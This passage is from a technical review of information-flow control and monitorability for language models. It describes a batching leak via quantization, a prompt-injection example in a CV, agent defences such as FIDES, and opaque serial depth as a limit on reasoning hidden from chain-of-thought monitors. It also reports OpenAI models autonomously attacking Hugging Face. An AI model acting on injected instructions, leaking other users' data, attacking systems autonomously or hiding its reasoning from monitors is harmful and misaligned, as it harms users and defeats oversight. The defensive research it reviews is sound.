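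The same rules apply to expert layers. If an expert picks its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, the selection depends on every user, and the labels mix. Mixtral's default routing keeps users separate by choosing experts for each token individually, but the checker may be unable to prove this. Fast implementations gather the tokens for each expert into a tensor whose length depends on the data, and the checker accepts only fixed sizes. An engineer could instead run all eight experts on every token and multiply the unwanted results by zero. This would keep the shapes fixed and the labels separate, but it would take four times as much expert computation as running two experts per token.

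### A leak through dynamic quantization

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Dynamic quantization chooses the conversion scale at run time, from the data that happens to be in the tensor. ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear* specifies an operator that converts a tensor x of 32-bit numbers into integers from 0 to 255:

scale = (max(0, largest x) − min(0, smallest x)) / 255

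zero point = round(−min(0, smallest x) / scale)

y = round(x / scale) + zero point

The operator also clips results that fall outside 0 to 255, and it sets the scale to 1 if every element is zero. The formula always includes zero in the range. Subtracting the zero point from y and multiplying by the scale approximately recovers x.

The largest and smallest values come from the whole tensor, including every user in the batch. Suppose user A's part of the tensor is [0.40, 1.00] and user B's is [2.00, 2.55]. The range runs from 0 to 2.55, so the scale is 0.01 and the zero point is 0. If B's last value becomes 255, the scale rises to 1.

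| B's values | Scale | A's values as integers | A's values recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2.00, 2.55] | 0.01 | [40, 100] | [0.40, 1.00] |
| [2.00, 255] | 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

A's 0.40 has become 0, although A changed nothing.

To find the leak, the checker does not need any of these numbers. A's elements start with (∅, 1, 1) and B's with (∅, 2, 2). The operators that find the smallest and largest elements read the whole tensor, so their results have (∅, 1, 2). Subtraction and division carry this triple into the scale and the zero point. The last step divides A's elements by the scale, which gives

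(∅, 1, 1) ⋆ (∅, 1, 2) = (∅, 1, 2).

B's elements get the same triple. Unless a later operator discards these values, the mixed labels reach the outputs and the checker does not certify the graph.

A test might easily miss this leak, because only changes to the extremes of the range affect A's numbers. If B changes 2.00 to 2.10, the largest value is still 2.55 and A's numbers stay the same. The labels also cover changes to the extremes, because they describe all possible values.

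Computing a separate scale for each row removes the problem. A's scale is then 1.00/255, whatever B sends, and it carries only A's label.

Küchler and colleagues thought the leak might be difficult to exploit. The following year, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues exploited it on small language models in *Quantamination* (2026). Their attacker shares a batch with one victim and compares small changes in the attacker's own output probabilities with the changes that candidate tokens would cause. On three models with 1 million to 135 million parameters, the attack identified at least 99.6% of the victim's tokens.

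That figure excludes attempts that exceeded four hours. On text from Wikipedia, 96 of 100 attempts finished for one general-purpose model and 88 for another, but only 12 finished for a model trained on children's stories. The method also requires the same prompt to produce exactly the same output every time. When the team sent the same prompt 20 times to a commercially hosted model, with random token sampling supposedly switched off, the probabilities still varied. The team has therefore demonstrated the attack under controlled conditions, but not against a busy commercial service.

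According to Foerster and colleagues, vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, uses one scale for the whole batch by default in one of its 8-bit modes. So do the dynamic quantization tools of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. Most language-model servers compute a separate scale for each token when they quantize to 8-bit integers, which preserves accuracy better and can be faster on a GPU. Yona and colleagues' rule that users cannot affect each other in models without expert layers can therefore fail if an engineer later quantizes the model with one scale for the whole batch.

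### A false alarm

Suppose a graph computes A + (B − B) and returns the result to user A. The difference B − B has label 2, and adding A gives (∅, 1, 2), so the checker reports a leak. In ordinary arithmetic the result is always A, so the warning is a false alarm, like the one for x − x in the previous section.

Küchler and colleagues write that a model is safe for batching "if and only if" each output element carries just the expected label. Strictly, only the "if" part is true. A model with mixed labels may still be safe, because mixed labels mean only that the checker could not prove isolation.

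In floating-point arithmetic, the warning in this example can be correct. If B is infinite, perhaps because an earlier multiplication overflowed, B − B is "not a number", and so is the sum, so B can affect A's output. An engineer who knows that B is always finite can delete the redundant subtraction and run the checker again.

### The survey of public models

To find out how often the checker gives a useful answer, Küchler and colleagues ran it on models from the ONNX Community collection on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They selected the versions that use 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating-point numbers from all 519 repositories with permissive licences, which gave 1,680 files totalling about a terabyte.

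The checker proved 361 of these files free of leakage between users. It found leakage in another 269, which the team traced to DynamicQuantizeLinear. Each file took at most 30 minutes on a cloud machine with 32 virtual processors, and a developer needs to run the analysis only once for each model and set of shapes.

The remaining 1,050 files, or 62.5%, received neither verdict, because ONNX's own validity check rejected the file, the size of some tensor remained undetermined, the model did not process batches or its batch dimension was unclear, or the model contained an operator without a label rule. A model that never processes batches has no isolation to prove, but others in this group may well leak. The team had to guess the meaning of many inputs from their names and check special cases by hand, which an engineer who knows the model could do more easily.

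Among the 630 files with a verdict, 43% leaked. This probably overstates how common the problem is among models in general, because the team deliberately selected 8-bit versions and some repositories contributed several files. Küchler and colleagues did not test how well the checker detects planted backdoors, because the label rules flag their attacks by construction. However, a mistake in the code for one operator's rule would undermine the certificate of every graph that uses that operator.

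### Limits of the certificate

Each proof covers one fixed set of input shapes, because the checker has to build shadow tensors of definite size, whereas shape inference can leave the batch size as a symbol. An attacker could therefore plant a backdoor that activates only at an unchecked batch size, such as 17. Küchler and colleagues advise checking every variant that is deployed.

This number can be large for a language model. If the shapes depend only on the batch size, up to 64, and the length of the text, up to 4,096 tokens, there are 262,144 combinations. If a service pads both to the next power of two, there are only 91 combinations, which would take less than two days at 30 minutes each.

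The checker also needs a rule for every operator in the graph, and new operators appear constantly. It does not handle tensors whose shapes depend on the data, or models that rebuild the graph on each run. Even a certified graph may give a user slightly different numerical results when the batch size changes, because GPU software may then add numbers in a different order.

A proof that the graph keeps users separate does not cover mistakes in the serving program, and such mistakes have exposed real users' data. In 2023 a caching bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles and histories of other people's chats, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix the bug. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports a similar weakness in llama-server, another program for running language models. A client with its own valid key asked the server to restore another client's saved state, and the request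 succeeded in all 200 trials.

In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply labels to the running system so that users don't have to trust the serving program. To show the danger of trusting it, they took control of vLLM through a known vulnerability and changed which blocks of memory it passed to the GPU. When users named Alice and Bob sent greetings at the same time, the model addressed both as Alice.

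In GIFT, the serving program handles only text encrypted with a different key for each user. A separate monitor of 5,600 lines of code decrypts the text, passes it to the GPU and records one owner for each segment of GPU memory. Before starting a kernel (a small GPU program that carries out one or more operators), the monitor applies a rule prepared in advance to work out who will own the output. If the kernel would mix two users' data, the monitor does not start it. Most of this bookkeeping runs on the CPU while the GPU is busy, so throughput fell by at most about 5%. In a version that also protects against an untrusted cloud provider, it fell by up to 10.7%.

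GIFT works with whatever shapes arise, so it doesn't need a separate proof for each shape as the checker does. But it blocks violations as they occur and can't guarantee before deployment that a model will run without them. Its rules also take manual work. The team drew a flow graph for each of 29 kernel families and confirmed it with symbolic execution, which follows a program's paths with unknowns in place of its inputs. If a kernel's source code is unavailable, the user must estimate its rule from samples, which could miss a flow.

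Neither system covers timing or other side channels, which leak information through a program's physical behaviour. Many servers save the processed beginnings of recent prompts and respond faster when a new prompt starts with the same words. An attacker can measure the delay to learn what someone else sent, and Foerster and colleagues cite a 2025 attack that reconstructed earlier users' prompts this way. *SparLeak* (2026) describes a channel in sparse attention, a technique that saves time by reading only selected parts of the stored text. The selection depends on the prompt, so an attacker who observes memory accesses on a shared GPU can learn properties of a user's query, and even the tokens the model generates, without sending the model any requests.

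## Tracking information flow between tokens in a prompt

A single request often contains text from people with different interests. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer et al., 2026) gives the example of a company that screens job applicants with a language model. The company's instructions require at least five years of relevant experience. One applicant has far less, but the CV contains a line telling the model to recommend this candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the model does so. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that the model was only meant to process as data.

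Labeling data by user cannot detect this attack, because the instructions and the CV belong to the same request. An analyst could instead label the company's tokens as trusted and the applicant's as untrusted, then try to prove that no untrusted token can affect the recommendation. The analyst could similarly label text as secret or public to show that a public answer reveals no secrets.

### Labels in an attention layer

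Language models move information between tokens through attention. For each token i, an attention layer computes three vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Leaving out a constant scale factor, a layer with three tokens then computes

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ + mask(i, j)

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / [exp(score(i, 1)) + exp(score(i, 2)) + exp(score(i, 3))]

output(i) = weight(i, 1) v₁ + weight(i, 2) v₂ + weight(i, 3) v₃.

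The causal mask, which should block information from later tokens, has these values:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Output 2 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each token starts with its own number as its label. Under the plain rules, score(1, 3) gets the labels {1, 3} because it combines q₁ with k₃, and adding a constant from the mask doesn't change the labels. The denominator for output 1 adds up all three scores in the row, so it gets {1, 2, 3}. Every weight and every output then gets {1, 2, 3}, as if there were no mask.

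A more precise analysis tracks known constants along with labels. Minus infinity plus any finite number is minus infinity, so score(1, 3) is a constant and needs no label. Its exponential is zero, the resulting weight is zero, and zero times v₃ is zero. The same holds for token 2, so output 1 depends only on token 1. Repeating this for the other rows gives {1, 2} for output 2 and {1, 2, 3} for output 3.

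Most other operators in a language model process each token separately, so the result holds for any number of layers. One exception is dynamic quantization with one scale for the whole tensor, which mixes tokens just as it mixes users. An analyst can check causality using only the largest label on each output, since output i must not depend on any token after token i.

### What the mask rule assumes

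The rule that zero times a value is zero fails in floating-point arithmetic if the value is infinite or "not a number" (NaN). If v₃ overflows to infinity, zero times v₃ is NaN, and adding it to the other terms makes output 1 NaN, so token 3 changes output 1 despite the mask. The scores have a similar problem, because plus infinity added to minus infinity is also NaN. An engineer can avoid the problem with the scores by overwriting masked scores instead of adding to them, but avoiding the problem with the values requires a proof that they stay finite, or code that skips masked tokens.

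Some models use a large finite constant, such as −10,000, in place of minus infinity. In exact arithmetic, every masked token then has a tiny positive weight, so information flows from later tokens to earlier ones. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an exponential rounds to zero once its input falls below about −104. Softmax code usually subtracts the largest score in the row first, so a masked weight is exactly zero if its score is more than 104 below the largest. If every score lies between −1,000 and 1,000 before masking, a masked score is at most −9,000 and the largest unmasked score is at least −1,000, so the gap is at least 8,000. But the bound of 1,000 depends on the learned weights, so causality is a behavioural property when the mask is finite.

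### One untrusted sentence labels the whole answer

Even a perfect analysis of the mask proves little about prompt injection. It shows that a CV cannot change the model's internal values for instructions that come before it. But the model computes the first token of its answer from its values for the last prompt token, which may depend on every earlier token. That first token therefore gets the "untrusted" label. The serving program appends it to the prompt, so the rest of the answer gets the label too.

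An output can be labeled "untrusted" because of untrusted text that had no effect on it. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the population of New York City. A search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one that gives around 8 million. The model answers 8.4 million, which it could have taken from the trusted page alone, but the answer still gets the "untrusted" label. Security researchers call the gradual spread of such labels "label creep". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the movement of labels through language models as an open problem, and for now assumes that an output carries the labels of all its inputs.

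More precise transfer rules would not solve the problem, because the label marking the answer as untrusted is usually correct. Non-interference requires the answer to stay the same whatever text the untrusted page contains, and some other text would probably have changed it. The options are to change the model, restrict what enters it, accept a weaker property, or control what happens to its output.

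### A separate module for each access domain

*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan et al., 2023) changes the model to protect its training data. Its motivating example is a company that wants to train a coding assistant on all its code, even though each engineer may read only some of it. The method divides the training data into access domains and trains a small module on each, leaving the shared weights unchanged. For each request, it runs up to three of the modules that the user may access and combines their outputs.

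The system must also choose the modules without using forbidden data. An ordinary router learns from the whole training set, so its choices could reveal something about domains the user cannot access. Tiwari and colleagues instead compare the request with a summary vector for each permitted domain. This guarantees non-interference for training data, meaning that changing the data in a forbidden domain cannot change the model's output probabilities.

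They measured the loss of accuracy by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On text from 50 Reddit communities, the modular model's perplexity was 38% lower than that of a model trained only on public data when the user could access every domain, and 11.5% lower when the user could access just one. An unprotected model trained on all the data reduced perplexity by 48%. For code, the reductions were 44–62%, against roughly 75% without protection. Generation took at most 1.9% longer and used up to 13% more memory per GPU, but the system ran its three modules in parallel on three GPUs.

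The guarantee does not cover the prompt. If a user pastes in a secret document or a malicious CV, its tokens still mix with the others.

### Restricting what the model reads

A simpler method is to keep forbidden text out of the prompt. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, use a model trained on public data and add private documents only when someone makes a request. If several people are writing a report together, the system retrieves only documents that all of them may read. Let D be the full collection, U the group of users and D_U the documents that everyone in U may read. The system computes

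f(x, D, U) = g(x, D_U)

for a request x, where g is the model. Documents outside D_U never reach the model, so non-interference follows without any analysis of its weights.

Wutschitz and colleagues tested the method by having GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, predict the abstracts of scientific articles in an Elsevier collection. Given the first tenth of each abstract, the model had a perplexity of 10.9 without retrieval and 9.71 with access to other articles by the same authors. Training it on every article, which would protect none of them, gave 10.6. The access rule therefore did not make the system worse than the unprotected alternative. However, the rule hurts predictions when it blocks the most useful document, since retrieving from the article itself reduced perplexity to 7.40.

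The same method works for trust if the system retrieves only trusted documents. But a user who wants a summary of a stranger's email needs the model to read untrusted text.

### Dropping labels that seem not to matter

Siddiqui and colleagues generate an answer from all the documents and then try to remove labels from it. They check whether the answer remains about as probable when the model receives only the trusted documents. If it does, they generate a new answer from those documents alone, label it "trusted" and discard the first one.

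The label on the new answer is correct even if the influence estimate is wrong, because the prompt that produced the answer contained no untrusted text. But the decision to relabel still depends on the first answer, and therefore on every document. If the documents were secret rather than untrusted, an outsider could learn something about them by observing whether the system releases an answer. The method's guarantee for the whole system is therefore weaker than non-interference.

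The team tested the method with two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. On questions about pairs of news articles, a less restrictive label was possible in 647 cases, and the method found it in 57% of them with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. In a test of 20 conversations in which the model used search tools, the method succeeded in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger, and the new answers matched the reference answers about as well as the originals did. The method requires extra model calls. Two labels require only a few, but the number can grow exponentially with the number of documents if every document has a different label. An attacker can also add distracting text that prevents the system from removing the "untrusted" label.

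Štorek and colleagues measure influence as a quantity of information. Their method, GIF, takes one passage in a prompt and considers small random changes to its embedding, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. If the changes have variance τ, the score is

GIF(τ) = ½ log det(I + τM),

where I is the identity matrix and the matrix M describes how strongly each direction of change shifts the probabilities of the next token. In the CV example, the injected line scored 82 bits, the company's instructions 27 and the remaining text 16.

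The team proved that the score bounds the actual information flow, apart from an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero, and checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant. The theorem applies only to small changes around one particular prompt, but an attacker can write a completely different sentence. For example, the function ReLU(x − 1) has a measured flow of zero at x = 0 because small changes to x have no effect there, yet setting x to 5 raises the output from 0 to 4. A score of zero therefore does not guarantee that a passage is harmless.

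GIF is more useful for screening. Štorek and colleagues used it to select the most influential passages for a second language model to judge. That model detected violations about as well as when it read the full record, or somewhat better. On two sets of tests with long records, showing it only the top passages cut its token use by 63–73%. They also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could compute the scores for a model 200 times larger with almost no loss in detection.

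### Labels in the software around the model

The remaining approach treats the model as a single operator whose output carries the labels of all its inputs, and puts the controls in the surrounding program. It suits agents, systems in which a language model repeatedly requests actions such as reading a file or sending a message. The program that carries out these requests can refuse any that break a rule. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) proposed keeping untrusted information out of an agent's planning stage. Siddiqui and colleagues list CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, among the systems that enforce guarantees on an agent's actions even if an attacker can fool the model.

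*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, which applies two main rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the request, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. On their own, these rules would make an agent nearly useless, because reading one outside email would block every consequential action afterwards.

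FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the actions. If a user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague, the steps are:

1. The program reads the emails, stores them in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
2. A second model, which cannot request any actions, summarises the emails, and the program stores the summary in another variable.
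3. The planning model requests a message to the colleague, and the program inserts the summary.

An instruction hidden in an email cannot redirect the message, because the planning model never reads the email. The instruction can still corrupt the summary, for example by making it empty. If the next action depends on an email's contents, such as whether it proposes a meeting, the second model can return a single yes or no. A policy may treat this one-bit answer as safe enough to act on, although it comes from untrusted text.

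The formal guarantee is explicit secrecy, which is weaker than non-interference. It ensures that changing secret data cannot change anything public when the sequence of actions is fixed, but it allows implicit flows through the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues accept this because full non-interference would in effect prevent an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret.

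They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 user tasks with matching injection attacks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Against a basic agent without checks, 152 attacks succeeded. With the rules switched on, none did, apart from a few cases that the benchmark counted as successes but the team judged harmless. The cost was a large drop in completed tasks, even without an attacker:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
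|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic agent with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four areas, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks. The basic agent completed 42% with the same checks and 84% without them. Some failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, and using o1, a later OpenAI model, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. A better model cannot remove the other failures, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and an injection attack relies on the same behavior.

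Two proposals from 2026 also track how data influences an agent's choices. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents and proves that it satisfies a form of non-interference, meaning that secret inputs cannot change the probabilities of public outputs, although they may affect whether the program finishes. An analysis that ignores how data influences choices can miss leaks. For example, a program could compare each digit of a secret PIN with the numbers 0 to 9 and send a different fixed message for each match, revealing the whole PIN without copying it.

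*SPA* (2026) uses static analysis to prevent such leaks. A model writes a plan, and a verifier goes through it before the agent carries it out. For a step s that uses variables x₁ to xₙ, the verifier computes

label(s) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ),

where ⊔ combines labels and pc is the label of the conditions that determine whether the step runs. If a plan sends a fixed greeting only when a confidential file contains a certain name, the greeting gets the "confidential" label, and the verifier rejects the plan if the recipient may not read that file. The plan is an ordinary short program, so the verifier can track labels through its branches and loops without analysing the model that wrote it.

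## Measuring serial computation between readable steps

Labels can show which text may have influenced an agent's action, but not the reasoning that led the model to take it. To find that out, companies often read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. In July 2026 several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face. According to the policy expert Peter Wildeford, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

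A model might instead plan silently and write something harmless. The argument that Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can do little silent planning depends on the shape of their computation graph. While a Transformer computes one token, information moves up through a fixed number of layers. Attention also carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down to a lower layer. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes it as a token, which the serving program feeds back in. Reasoning that takes more sequential steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through text, where a person or a monitoring program can read it.

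Tomek Korbak and colleagues made this argument informally in 2025. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes it using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation between steps that a person can read. Static analysis can bound this length.

### Depth as a property of circuits

Counting layers would be simpler, but nobody has a precise definition of a layer. One engineer may count a normalisation step separately and another may not, and an attention layer does more work in sequence than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. An arithmetic circuit is a graph without cycles in which every node, or gate, performs one elementary operation on numbers. They allow two kinds of gate:

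- an associative operation on two numbers, such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum;
- a function of one number that consists of analytic (very smooth) pieces, such as ReLU or the exponential.

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from an input to an output. With one processor per gate, the running time is proportional to the depth, so depth measures only the work that has to happen in sequence. The definition assumes that all numbers have the same fixed precision, and a network that used far more bits than usual would need separate treatment.

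Many different circuits compute the same function, so the depth of a network with weights θ is a minimum over circuits:

Depth(f_θ) = min over circuits C of the longest path in C,

where C must compute f_θ and its size must be at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without the size limit, a circuit could simply store the right answer for every possible input. For n inputs, such a lookup table needs a depth of only about n, but its size grows exponentially.

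A language model runs its network once per token, so the analyst joins these runs into one large circuit. The analyst then marks some nodes as readable, normally the prompt and output tokens. Each readable node is a function of the readable nodes before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth among these functions.

### Following the longest path

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes the network is an upper bound on the minimum. The model's computation graph becomes such a circuit once the analyst splits operators that combine more than two numbers into two-input operations. For example, adding eight numbers takes three rounds, with four additions in parallel in the first round, two in the second, and one in the third. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

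The calculation fits the pattern of abstract values and transfer rules. The abstract value of a tensor is a single number, the most gates that any path to it has crossed since the last readable node. Readable nodes start at zero, and for every other node v with inputs u₁ to uₖ,

depth(v) = cost(v) + max(depth(u₁), …, depth(uₖ)).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output:

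| Operation | Gates added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First layer: multiply the input by a weight | 1 | 1 |
| First layer: ReLU | 1 | 2 |
| Second layer: multiply four inputs by weights | 1 | 3 |
| Second layer: add the four products | 2 | 5 |
| Second layer: ReLU | 1 | 6 |
| Output: multiply four inputs by weights | 1 | 7 |
| Output: add the four products | 2 | 9 |

The layers contribute a total depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The four neurons in a layer work in parallel, so widening a layer adds depth only through any extra rounds of addition in the next one. The digit network performs 95,280 multiplications per image, but the same rules give it a depth of only 20. The first matrix multiplication and ReLU, which combine 784 pixels, contribute 12, and the second matrix multiplication contributes 8.

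The team automated the method in a calculator that reads a model's jaxpr, JAX's list of typed equations. About 75 kinds of operation cover all of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Most add either nothing to the serial depth, like reshaping, or 1, like applying a function to each element. Seven combine many numbers at once, and another eleven need special handling, in some cases because they contain further jaxprs. Users have to work out the depth of any unsupported operation by hand.

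None of these depth values depends on the learned weights, so a bound such as "the depth is at most 9" is a structural property that a developer can certify before training. The exact minimum depth can depend on the weights, since a network whose weights are all zero computes a constant and needs no depth.

### The bounds for Gemma 3

The team also calculated bounds by hand for four Gemma 3 models, with T standing for the number of tokens in the text:

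| Model | Formula by hand | By hand, longest text | Calculator, longest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The longest text is about 32,000 tokens for the smallest model and 128,000 for the others. Length has little effect on the number of steps because attention uses a tree of additions to combine contributions from all the tokens. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps for the largest model.

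The calculator's bounds are 27–29% higher because programmers don't write their code to minimise depth. Suppose a neuron multiplies six inputs by weights, adds the products and then adds a bias. Computed as written, this takes one multiplication, three rounds of addition and one more addition for the bias, for a depth of 5. Treating the bias as a seventh term in the sum reduces the depth to 4. A person can spot such reductions, but checking a new architecture by hand takes hours, while the calculator takes seconds.

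Changing the permitted gates changes the numbers much more. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the results and apply ReLU. The paper reduces the bound for the 1B model to 1,954 by merging operations in this way, packing two 16-bit numbers into one value and running normalisation steps in parallel with other steps.

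The three depths for the same model, 5,728, 4,490 and 1,954, are compatible, but a depth is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated. Sheffield and colleagues advise companies with secret architectures to report depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both the same way. They also replace the polynomial size limit with a fixed maximum of 10²⁶ gates, because a polynomial limit is meaningful only for a family of increasingly large networks, not for a single network.

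### How the architecture changes the bound

For other designs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how the bound grows with the number of layers L, the number of values D that represent each token, and the number of tokens T, ignoring constant factors.

| Design | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with R reasoning steps in unreadable vectors | R L (log T + log D) |
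| Text diffusion with readable tokens after each step | One pass through the network |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between requests | No bound in terms of L, D and T |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so an unreadable path can run the length of the text. For some recurrent models, such as Mamba, a bound based on that path's length is far too high. Developers usually run Mamba token by token, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that an equivalent parallel calculation adds only a logarithmic factor to the depth. Since depth is defined as the minimum over equivalent circuits, Mamba's is only moderately higher than a Transformer's.

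Reasoning in vectors increases the depth much more. In a design called COCONUT, the model feeds its final hidden state back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. A thousand such steps multiply the depth by a thousand. Persistent memory is worse still, because the model can read a stored vector, process it further and write it back with each request.

Ordinary scaling increases depth slowly by comparison. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a text chain of thought that scored above 17,000 on their measure. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will double every three to four years.

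### Do expert layers reduce depth?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the calculator to compare Gemma 3 12B, a dense model that uses all its weights for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model they built for the comparison, which uses 11.4 billion of its 91.3 billion parameters for each token. The depth bound was 11,268 for Gemma and 4,096 for the mixture-of-experts model. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are likely to have lower depth than dense ones.

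However, the mixture-of-experts model also has only 28 layers, compared with 48 in Gemma 3 12B, and the team analysed it on 512 tokens, compared with about 128,000 for Gemma. The difference in input length hardly matters, since by the hand formula it accounts for only 128 of Gemma's 8,754 steps. The number of layers matters much more, since scaling Gemma's automatic bound down proportionally to 28 layers gives about 6,570, which removes roughly two-thirds of the gap. Some of the rest may come from Gemma's extra normalisation steps, which make up 50 of the 179 steps in a typical layer of the 12B model.

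The comparison doesn't show that replacing a dense layer with experts makes that layer shallower. Experts could still reduce a model's depth indirectly, because they let a designer add parameters in parallel instead of adding layers.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* They report a bound of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, compared with 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter dense version. They attribute the excess to a sorting step that groups tokens by expert for speed. The program later undoes the sort, so an ideal circuit could omit it, but the calculator still counts it.

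### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, adapts the same 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to text diffusion. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 steps. Each step passes the next one the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that averages the representations of possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A person can read the tokens but can't read the vectors without further work.

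Engels and colleagues calculated the depth both ways, for texts of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Bound | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last figure assumes all 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the depth to about a third. The unnecessary sort also inflates the bound for Gemma 4, so removing it might change the ratios.

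To decide which calculation applies, the team tested how much information the vectors carry. They kept the probabilities of tokens that the model considered at least 3% likely and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the others. Scores on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks did not fall. They then examined the tokens they had kept on 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85% matched or resembled a token in the final text at most ten positions away. Most of the information therefore seems to consist of guesses about the final text.

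The exceptions can matter because someone who sees only the finished text would miss a digit that the calculation needed. The team asked the model to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers and only then replaced it with "Gold".

DiffusionGemma scored about the same as Gemma 4 on tests of how well a monitor could infer facts about a model's reasoning from its output. But DiffusionGemma's answers usually filled several canvases, which it writes in order, as an ordinary model writes tokens. The tests could therefore have missed unreadable reasoning within a single canvas.

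### Deciding which steps are readable

The two DiffusionGemma figures differ by a factor of 26 entirely because of a human judgement about which nodes are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to make this judgement. An analyst can test whether people, or language models standing in for them, can answer questions about the computation from a node's contents. The analyst can also consider how the node was trained. A node that learned to imitate human writing is likely to be readable, unless other training pressures have since outweighed the pressure to imitate.

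Sheffield and colleagues want a rule that determines before training whether a node is readable. A node counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, its possible outputs still have the meanings they acquired that way, and nobody has altered the model to treat them as another kind of data. DiffusionGemma's vectors fail this test, so its depth is high whatever later experiments find. Sheffield and colleagues welcome such experiments but expect them to become less effective as models grow.

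The two groups also disagree about a design that passes forward a weighted mixture of several tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the mixtures as readable because the training is unchanged and in practice only a few tokens carry much weight, while Sheffield and colleagues do not because the model's original training didn't include such mixtures. For a model that takes a thousand reasoning steps, the two classifications give serial depths that differ by a factor of about a thousand.

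### Does hard reasoning need depth?

A depth bound matters for safety only if dangerous tasks need more serial computation than the bound allows. Experience with language models gives this condition some support. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues) observes that progress on hard mathematics stalled until chain of thought added intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues) offers a theoretical explanation, which is that writing out the steps lets a Transformer do inherently serial computation that it otherwise cannot, especially if it has few layers.

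Proving that a particular task needs great depth is much harder. Complexity theorists conjecture that some problems solvable in polynomial time have no circuit of polynomial size and low depth, meaning depth of at most a fixed power of log n for inputs of length n. If this conjecture, written P ≠ NC, is true, one such problem is planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions when their results are uncertain. The conjecture is widely accepted but unproved, and in November 2026 Sheffield and colleagues still described the need for depth as something complexity theorists believe.

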